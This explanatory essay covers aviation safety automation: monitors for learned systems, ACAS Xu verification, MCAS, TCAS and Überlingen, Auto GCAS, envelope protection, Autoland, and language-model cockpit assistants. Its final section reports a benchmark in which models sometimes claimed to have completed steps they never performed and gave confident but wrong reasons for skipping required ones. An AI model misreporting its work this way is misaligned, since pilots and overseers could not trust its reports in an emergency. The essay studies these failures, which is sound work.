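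Another limit is that the bound covers only violations the monitor misses, so the fallback still has to work. Also, *m* is a degree of belief about one design. If the monitor has a fault, every aircraft of that type has it, and the true rate could be as high as *r*. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider the further problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two systems may be linked. An assessor who sees the main system fail may doubt that its developers understood the requirements, and so trust their monitor less too.

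The argument holds even if the main system is not conventional, so Rushby applies it to learned systems in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides on machine learning in aircraft and cars. A neural network would be a poor monitor, however, because it has training data instead of explicit requirements, so nobody can make a strong case that it is free of faults.

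### What did formal checking prove about ACAS Xu?

Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself is safe. The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It instructs a drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. The original design is a conventional lookup table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, so researchers proposed neural networks that do the same job in about 3 megabytes. Only that version, which uses 45 small networks, is machine-learned.

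*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool for checking such networks mathematically and tried it on the ACAS Xu prototype. This kind of tool can check a property, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn", for a whole range of inputs at once. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of the possible inputs. The proofs rule out every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions, and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

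These proofs cover single outputs, but a collision results from a sequence. The drone turns, its position relative to the other aircraft changes, and a second later the network issues new advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified the whole sequence, but for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of the real ones.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried the same for the early ACAS Xu networks. They started from every possible near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same height within 500 feet, and worked backwards second by second to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to one. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite. They also assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience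 to every advisory and an intruder that flew straight.

Even so, the search found near-collisions within a minute, and they also happened with the original networks, without the rounding. In one near-collision, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

Bak and Tran could prove the network safe only for drones flying at roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, faster than an airliner normally cruises, and only when its inputs are rounded. Restricting the network to those conditions would therefore exclude nearly every drone.

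Simulation would have made the networks look safer. When the two aircraft started at different heights, most batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained no near-collision. Bak and Tran's results apply to the early networks and don't show how safe the lookup table is. But they suggest that a network can give sensible advice in every case its developers thought to check and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

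### How Boeing loosened the limits on MCAS

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software with an authority limit, and two crews and their passengers died after Boeing raised that limit. The MAX's engines were bigger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Certification rules required the control column to become heavier to pull as the aircraft neared a stall. To restore that resistance, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

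In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Test flights then revealed a similar problem at low speed, where the g-force is ordinary, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half the stabiliser's nose-down travel, because the tail has less effect at low speed. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger MCAS on its own. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

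The new limit applied to each activation, and nothing capped the total. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but five seconds later it could start again if the sensor still read high. Pulling the column back, which stopped the stabiliser moving nose-down on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS as a runaway stabiliser and switch off the electric trim. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated a failed sensor. A failed sensor also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so real crews faced a much more confusing situation. They also did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had persuaded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave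 it out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed had not heard that it now worked at low speed.

On 29 October 2018, a recently fitted sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by switching off the electric trim.

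Boeing and the FAA then told crews to respond by switching off the electric trim. When a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the pilots did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide.

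The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling the column. Crews now read about MCAS in their manuals and practise handling its failures in a simulator.

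The column-based limit is the most instructive change because it ties the software's authority to the crew's ability to recover. Boeing's earlier limits were set in degrees, which did not guarantee that the crew could recover. None of the mistakes depended on the software being conventional, so a machine-learned system with the same sensor and authority could have caused the same accidents.

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that regulators responded by asking SAE committees to bring human factors into safety assessments. Manufacturers test crew reactions by their own methods, but the industry still has no agreed best-practice document for these tests.

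### When the limits are wrong

Critics of confinement can argue that designers are most likely to set the wrong limits for emergencies. Suppose the road in the lorry example is wet, and the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second. The monitor still brakes only when the car is 26 metres from the lorry, and the car hits it at about 43 km/h. Or suppose the road is dry but a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The learned controller might have swerved into an empty lane, but the monitor can only brake, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 45 km/h.

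Something similar happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A conventional monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and so as a sign that the system carrying the data was faulty. But the Airbus A300 had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked as specified. Even being certain that it had no faults would not have helped, because the specification was wrong. Conventional flight-envelope protection has also acted on bad data, as on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008.

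Designers sometimes deliberately prevent a protection system from acting. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is excessive or a supporting subsystem has failed. These limits are sensible because the manoeuvre could make things worse, but a pilot in one of those conditions may badly need help.

Certifying a larger safe region is part of the answer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system that uses several fallback controllers and computes the safe region for the current context as it runs. In path-tracking tests for mobile robots, the system stayed safe under injected faults and protected a learned controller from its own errors. However, that task is very different from recovering a stalled airliner.

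Rushby replies that monitors should check high-level safety requirements instead of the specifications of individual components. An example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. One of its conventional fuel computers was issuing correct commands that never reached the pumps. A separate low-fuel alarm existed, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm early in the flight, whichever component was at fault.

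For a car, Rushby suggests that a learned system could find the lane while a monitor only checks for obstacles and oncoming traffic. This would have allowed the swerve into the empty lane, if the monitor could tell that the lane was empty. He is too confident when he says such monitors would "surely" have prevented three fatal crashes of partly automated cars. By his own account, two of the cars had failed to see a lorry and a pedestrian, and a monitor would have had to see them. Elsewhere in the slides, he says more cautiously that the idea needs research and that a monitor needs an unequivocal picture of its surroundings.

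High-level rules can also conflict. Staying clear of roads is a good rule for an aeroplane until its engines stop and a road is the only flat ground within reach. Rushby accepts that there may be no truly safe option, and that automation should then continue with the best one available rather than hand the problem to the pilot without warning. But a monitor that must find the least bad option needs much more judgement than one that checks whether the vehicle can still stop, and it loses some of the simplicity that made it trustworthy.

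A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms, which Rushby calls a "danger as well as nuisance". The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that the system would not be a nuisance if it activated only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off.

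The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor may be good enough if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a fault that makes it miss dangers. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, they want the chance of a fault that causes one to be about 1 in a million, unless testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one. An alarm about the A340's fuel would only have sent the pilots to a checklist, so a much weaker guarantee against false alarms would be enough. The monitor on Flight 903 could blank the pilots' displays during a stall, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design there.

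## When should a pilot yield to the machine?

Four automated systems in aviation already take precedence over pilots in a few kinds of emergency. They differ in what triggers them, how long anyone has to act and whether the pilot can cancel them. None of the four uses machine learning, so their safety records don't carry over to systems that do.

| System | What triggers it | Time available | Can the pilot cancel it? |
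|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Another aircraft is about to pass too close | About 35 seconds at cruising height | Physically yes, but the rules allow it only if the manoeuvre would itself be dangerous |
| Auto GCAS | The aircraft's predicted path touches the ground | About 1.5 seconds | Yes, though it does not ask first |
| Airbus flight-envelope protection | The aircraft nears a limit, such as a stall | None, since it acts at once | Not with the control stick |
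| Garmin Emergency Autoland | Someone presses a button, or the pilot seems unable to fly | Minutes | Yes |

### Why collision avoidance depends on obedience

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew about traffic 48 seconds before that point and tells them to climb or descend at 35 seconds, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The crew should respond within five seconds, without asking a controller first.

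*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses a manoeuvre. It projects what would happen if the aircraft climbed or descended, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves enough room. In one example, the aircraft need to be 400 feet apart. Stopping the climb would not achieve that, and descending at 2,500 feet a minute would be more than necessary, so TCAS tells the crew to descend at 1,500.

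If both aircraft have TCAS, they need to go opposite ways. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower address chooses first. If it is going to climb, it sends the other a message meaning "do not climb", which limits the other system to downward manoeuvres.

Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft has it, and by about 62 when both have it and both crews respond. If one crew ignores a TCAS instruction, most of the extra protection is lost. If a crew does the opposite, the result may be worse than having no TCAS, because the other aircraft's manoeuvre only works if that crew follows its own instruction.

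The rule for a single alarm compares only how often the human and the machine fail, so it leaves out the need for the two crews to coordinate. A pilot might judge the traffic as well as TCAS does and still endanger both aircraft by acting on her own judgement, because the other crew can't know what she will decide.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on courses that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert and his telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger called three times but could not reach him.

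Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and the pilot in command ordered the descent. With 36 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS said "climb", but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down.

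The 757's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the instruction and began to descend, so both aircraft were now descending.

The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev and then told its crew that the other aircraft was on their right, although it was coming from their left. TCAS told the 757's crew to descend faster. Thirteen seconds before the collision, they reported that they were following TCAS, but the controller had gone back to his other screen. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot said again that it was telling them to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

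The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against their TCAS instruction. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to the controller, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The 757's operator used American guidance, which clearly gave priority to TCAS, and each crew acted as it had been trained.

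A worldwide rule to follow controllers over TCAS would not have prevented this collision. The controller never told the 757's crew to avoid the Tupolev, so they would still have followed TCAS and descended. Only TCAS gave the two aircraft compatible instructions.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction outranks a controller's, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a company blog post. Pilots may still decline the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The TCAS software now also has more elaborate logic for reversing an instruction partway through an encounter, which *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) attributes partly to Überlingen.

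Pilots still don't always obey. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory monitored responses to climb instructions around Boston in the mid-2000s, only about one crew in eight reacted as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes, and about one in four went the other way. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that the climb was unnecessary. These figures are old and come from one area, but the factor of 62 clearly depends on crews responding better than this. One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, as some Airbus aircraft can, so that the crew can disobey only by disconnecting it. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* examines this approach.

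Katz and colleagues report that the rate of mid-air collisions involving passenger and cargo jets has fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours, while traffic has grown eightfold. TCAS contributed to this decline, but radar, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, so the figures don't show how much of it was due to TCAS.

### The successor to TCAS

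As traffic has grown, TCAS has produced many unnecessary alerts, especially near busy airports. It is also difficult to improve because engineers wrote it as a large set of rules, and changing one can affect others unexpectedly. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of penalties for possible actions. The US standards body RTCA accepted it as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

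Engineers assign a penalty to each outcome, large for a collision and small for an instruction to the pilot. A computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. For each combination of height difference, climb rates and time remaining, it calculates the average penalty for giving each instruction and for giving none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 1 to an instruction. If the chance of a collision is 0.05% without an instruction and 0.01% with one, the average penalty is 0.5 without the instruction and 1.1 with it, so ACAS X stays silent. If the chances are 1% and 0.1%, the average penalties are 10 and 2, so it issues the instruction.

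The table also covers cases where acting early would be a mistake. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same height but still far away, ACAS X may wait until it is clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below. TCAS assumes that every pilot takes five seconds to respond, but ACAS X allows for a range of delays. It also allows for sensor errors, by averaging the table's values over several positions where the other aircraft might be.

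In simulated encounters, ACAS X has reduced both the risk of collision and the number of unnecessary alerts. Fewer unnecessary alerts should make pilots more willing to obey the real ones, but that depends on how crews behave in service. Because other aircraft still use TCAS, ACAS X coordinates with them in the same way TCAS does, and it still depends on both crews.

The table comes from optimisation, not from a network trained on examples. Katz and colleagues warn that machine-learned alternatives, such as the compressed networks for ACAS Xu, are often brittle. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of Katz's co-authors, whose early work led to ACAS X, says in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) that he worries about people depending on AI systems before anyone properly understands them.

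### A recovery that starts at the last moment

Auto GCAS continuously compares a fighter's predicted path with a stored terrain map. As soon as the predicted path touches the mapped terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5g until the aircraft is clear (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

It activates so late because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and it must not interfere. The late trigger also makes it easier to decide who should have authority. A pilot who had noticed the ground would almost certainly have pulled up by then, so the system's activation is evidence that she is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. In terms of the rule for one alarm, the alarm is very probably real and the human is very likely to fail.

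In 2016, a trainee in an F-16 lost consciousness during a hard turn over the south-western United States. He woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover" and saw the ground approaching fast. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had already begun to roll the aircraft upright, and he then pulled up. He would have crashed if the system had needed his approval to act.

Pilots can override Auto GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, so they can stop it if it activates by mistake. An unconscious pilot can't use the override, and a conscious one who understands the danger has no reason to.

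Counts of the lives saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system differ slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither page is dated. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) says that the system is being expanded and upgraded but gives no newer figure.

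Counting saves also requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which have a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed incidents, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

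The absence of crashes is better evidence. Hitting the ground in an undamaged aircraft used to account for about 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. According to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the F-16s had no such accident in the more than eight years after the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. But none of these figures measures how often the system activated unnecessarily.

Airliners could use a similar system. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that engineers see no reason against it, but that pilots insist on keeping final authority. It would also be technically harder than in a fighter, which can almost always escape by climbing straight ahead. An airliner climbs less steeply and may have to turn away from a mountain instead, so the software would have to choose between at least three manoeuvres. It would also have to act earlier, when an alert pilot might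 still be about to respond. Its activation would then be weaker evidence that the pilot had missed the danger, and false activations would probably be more common.

### Hard limits or strong resistance?

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of angle, speed and force. Airbus and Boeing disagree about how firm those limits should be. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Airbus computers can reject a command that breaks a limit, while Boeing's systems typically resist the pilot without stopping her.

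An Airbus pilot in normal conditions can't bank beyond 67 degrees, however far she pushes the stick. In a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn once the bank passes 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

Hard limits let a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance. If a mountain appears ahead, she can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will make the aircraft climb as steeply as they can without stalling it. Without that protection, she has a second or two to judge how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling.

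Boeing's approach is better in an emergency that the designers did not foresee. On China Airlines Flight 006, the crew pulled about 5g to bring the Boeing 747 out of its dive. That damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. An Airbus limits the pilot to 2.5g. Airbus's supporters can reply that hard limits might have prevented the roll that led to the dive, so the case can support either approach.

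Hard limits are most difficult to defend when the computers have bad data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight-control computers were designed to filter out a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the false value could get through.

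It did, and the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. They pushed the nose down sharply, and the captain's pull on the stick had no effect at first. The aircraft lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later the same thing happened, and it lost 400 feet. The two dives injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously, before the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

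The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the filter had a design flaw, which Airbus then corrected. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That is a low rate, and hard limits may well have prevented more harm than they caused here. Nobody can say how much more, because flights on which the computers prevent a stall usually produce no accident report.

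Airbus computers drop their hard limits when they detect unreliable data, and crews can remove the limits by switching off some of the computers. Neither safeguard was much help to people who had already hit the cabin ceiling. Pilots also need enough time and information to use any power they have to cancel the computer's commands, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Investigators traced the failure on Flight 72 to a rule containing a specific number, and engineers rewrote the rule. A machine-learned system would be harder to repair this way.

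### A landing that two able pilots left to the machine

Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for small aircraft, handles nearly the whole emergency. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport, tells air traffic control, flies there, lands and stops. Mint reports that over 2,000 aircraft have it. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

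According to Garmin, Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025 (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). A Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Autoland landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

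Early coverage, such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave a different account. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports that neither pilot was incapacitated, and heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. Autoland automatically radios that the pilot is incapacitated, which may explain the confusion.

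US officials have not settled the matter. In a statement printed in full in AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA said that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and did not mention incapacitation. The National Transportation Safety Board said only that it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *La prima volta dell'Autoland*. The best available account is that two conscious pilots chose to defer to the machine, but that account comes from the company that managed their aircraft.

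If that account is right, the arrangement worked sensibly. At 23,000 feet, people without extra oxygen lose their judgement within minutes and often don't notice. A system that asked such a pilot for permission might get a confident but wrong answer, or none. Autoland continues to a landing if nobody does anything, and pilots who are well can still take back control. However, one successful landing is weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail.

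### What if the pilot is the danger?

A conscious pilot can cancel Autoland and override Auto GCAS, which protects against a faulty machine but not against a pilot who wants to crash.

On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of flydubai Flight 1073, from Dubai to Tel Aviv, allegedly attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. The attorney general of the United Arab Emirates accuses him of planning to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport (Gulf News, *flydubai incident*, 2026), but the investigation is still open. ABC News reported that he sent the aircraft into a rapid dive before the captain and several passengers overcame him (Ya Libnan, *FlyDubai co-pilot was previously identified as security risk*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that 182 people were on board (Mediafax, *Un nou detaliu șocant în cazul atacului FlyDubai*, 2026). Two other pilots, who were travelling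 to Tel Aviv to fly the aircraft back, landed it at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

Accounts differ on how the rescuers got in. The Associated Press reported that the wounded captain opened the cockpit door, while the attorney general says that one of the travelling pilots noticed the door opening and closing and used the access code. The reinforced door could easily have kept them out. On Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, the co-pilot locked the captain out and flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He never exceeded the aircraft's hard limits, because he only had to command an ordinary descent.

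Mint describes a 2006 Boeing patent for an "uninterruptible" autopilot, which would detect a security breach, disconnect the cockpit controls and let a pilot on the ground fly the aircraft through an encrypted satellite link. Nobody has put it into service. Supporters of a system that can lock pilots out can argue that an airline should not have to rely on an injured captain and brave passengers, and that automatic landing already works.

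Hacking is the most obvious objection. A rogue pilot can destroy one aircraft, but someone who broke into the control link might seize many, and the crews could not take them back. Running the system entirely on board would remove the easiest way in. But software would then have to decide whether a pilot had become dangerous, and a struggle in the cockpit might look much like two pilots trying to recover a damaged aircraft.

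False triggers matter so much because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a pilot tries to crash an airliner once in 100 million flights and a lockout would stop every attempt. If it also locked out an innocent crew once in 10 million flights, there would be ten false lockouts for each attack it stopped. The system would do more good than harm only if fewer than one in ten of those false lockouts ended in an equally bad crash. An automatic landing system should meet that standard in ordinary conditions. But a failed sensor or damaged wing could trigger the lockout, and the automation would then have to fly the aircraft with the same problem.

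Letting people trigger the automatic landing would avoid some of these errors. Cabin crew could have a button that starts it and disables the cockpit controls. On Flight 1073, they might have pressed it within seconds of hearing the fight. But a hijacker could force a crew member to press it, which would take control away from the pilots without the hijacker having to get through the reinforced door. Requiring a second approval from the ground would make this harder, but it would bring back the delay and the need for a link to the ground.

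A more modest possibility is a version of Auto GCAS for airliners that pilots can't override. It would not have to judge anyone's intentions, since it would act only when the aircraft was about to hit the ground, and it could have stopped the Germanwings descent. But pilots sometimes have to put an aircraft down where there is no runway, as the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 did on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. The system would need an exception for such landings, which a rogue pilot could try to exploit by shutting down the engines. It would also have to allow aircraft to fly low near airports, and the flydubai co-pilot's alleged target was near one.

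## Can an AI be a useful partner in a cockpit emergency?

Many cockpit emergencies leave a crew minutes, or even an hour, to work out what has gone wrong and where to land. That is long enough for an AI to help as a partner, with the captain still making the decisions. Designers can draw on the training that airlines have used for more than forty years to teach pilots how to disagree with each other usefully.

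### How human crews share an emergency

Pilots learn this as crew resource management. It grew out of accidents in which someone in the cockpit noticed a danger but the captain did not act on it. At Tenerife in 1977, the captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began take-off while another 747 was still on the runway, and 583 people died. Sellen and Horvitz point to his junior crew's reluctance to challenge him. The next year, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew had mentioned the fuel but had not made him see how urgent the problem was. Rushby dates crew resource management from that crash.

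Someone must always be flying the aircraft, so one pilot holds it steady while the other looks for the fault, and they agree aloud who is doing what. When control passes between them, one says "your airplane" and the other says "my airplane", so that they never both fly or both assume the other is flying.

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, interviewed four experienced pilots about how crews handle emergencies. The captain has the final say, but airlines encourage copilots to challenge her. Checklists set out who does each step. The pilots know how the aircraft should respond to each step, so they soon notice when a checklist doesn't fit the problem and may then depart from it.

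An AI would have to do a lot to be a useful partner in an emergency: keep track of who is flying, announce what it is doing, point out the captain's mistakes and accept correction of its own. One of the interviewed pilots had tried a research prototype that failed to think ahead, and said he would have thrown a human copilot like that off the flight deck.

### Air India 855 and Qantas 32

Rushby cites two flights to show that an AI copilot should sometimes argue with the captain and sometimes take her advice.

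On 1 January 1978, Air India Flight 855, a Boeing 747, took off from Bombay at night and flew out over the sea, where the captain could see no horizon. His attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, failed and showed a bank to the right. He rolled left to correct it and kept rolling. The flight engineer told him not to go by that instrument, but only about five seconds before the aircraft hit the water. All 213 people on board died.

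An AI connected to the aircraft's other attitude indicators could have detected the disagreement almost at once, but it would still have had to convince the captain. According to Rushby, research on explaining AI decisions usually assumes a neutral listener who only needs to hear the reasons. In an emergency, the listener is often already fixed on a wrong idea. Rushby wants the AI to work out what the pilot believes and find the explanation that would change his mind. The captain could have dismissed the warning "you are banking left" because his instrument showed the opposite. Telling him "your indicator has failed, use the standby" would have explained the conflict.

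In 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 flying from Singapore to Sydney with 469 people on board. As Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* recounts, debris damaged the fuel tanks and cut hundreds of cables, so the computers were working from meaningless readings. They sent the crew a great many messages, some of them dangerous, including a suggestion to move fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. The crew disregarded the bad advice and landed safely.

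Both flights involved conventional instruments and automation. A machine-learned adviser on Flight 32 would have relied on the same broken sensors, and it might have made the bad advice sound more convincing. The crew were also unusually well placed to question the computers' advice, since there were five pilots in the cockpit and they had most of an hour to go through the messages.

A rule based on rank would have failed on one of the two flights. On both, other evidence in the cockpit contradicted the faulty source. The Air India crew had other attitude indicators, and the Qantas crew knew that an engine had exploded and that fuel was leaking. It therefore makes more sense to ask which view has independent evidence behind it than who is more senior or more certain. But checking the evidence takes time. By the time the Air India flight engineer spoke, only a system that could act without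 the captain's agreement, as Auto GCAS does, might still have saved the aircraft.

### Can a language model find the right procedure?

A more modest job for an AI partner is to find the right page of the manual. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University prototype that does this in a flight simulator. The prototype takes in live flight data and weather, searches the manuals for that type of aircraft, and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes a recommendation.

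The Stanford laboratory has since tested an assistant of this kind in flight. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes a trial in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, one with the assistant on an iPad and one without it. The researchers wanted to see how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures. FlightGlobal reported in early 2026 that the researchers were still analysing the results, and no paper reporting them had been found by October.

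Even good results from the trial wouldn't show much about how a startled airline crew would use the assistant, because test pilots on a planned test flight expect something to go wrong. The trial is also too small to measure rare mistakes. If the assistant gave a dangerous answer in 1 emergency out of 50, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 24 pilots saw one. The European project JARVIS has also tested a digital assistant with pilots in a simulator, recording their eye movements, decisions and workload. It had not yet reported its findings when CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* described it.

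The evidence is better on how language models go wrong when they work alone. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. The model could read the instruments and set the switches, while an imaginary human pilot did the flying. To succeed, the model had to achieve everything the aircraft's handbook required without breaking a safety rule.

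The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its attempts, and the worst in 12.3%. Each model tried every task three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on 53% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, that figure would have been about 38%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, so testing could help identify the tasks it handles dependably.

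In two-thirds of all failed attempts, the model achieved the essential results but left something else undone. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failures by four of the models to find out why. In 54%, the model gave no reason for skipping a step it had carried out in another attempt at the same kind of emergency, or for changing a correct setting to a wrong one. In 39%, it gave a reason for doing something that contradicted the handbook.

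Some of the models' reasons for their mistakes would sound sensible to a busy captain. One model left the standby battery off after an electrical fire because the fire procedure had included switching it off, although the handbook required the battery for restoring power. Another concluded that an active fire warning was left over from a fire that was already out. In some attempts, the model reported at the end that it had completed steps it never carried out.

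Different models also gave the same wrong reasons, so checking one language model with another may not help much. These shared mistakes were concentrated in 20 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its attempts at those tasks, but 80% on a comparison set that the weakest models had found equally hard.

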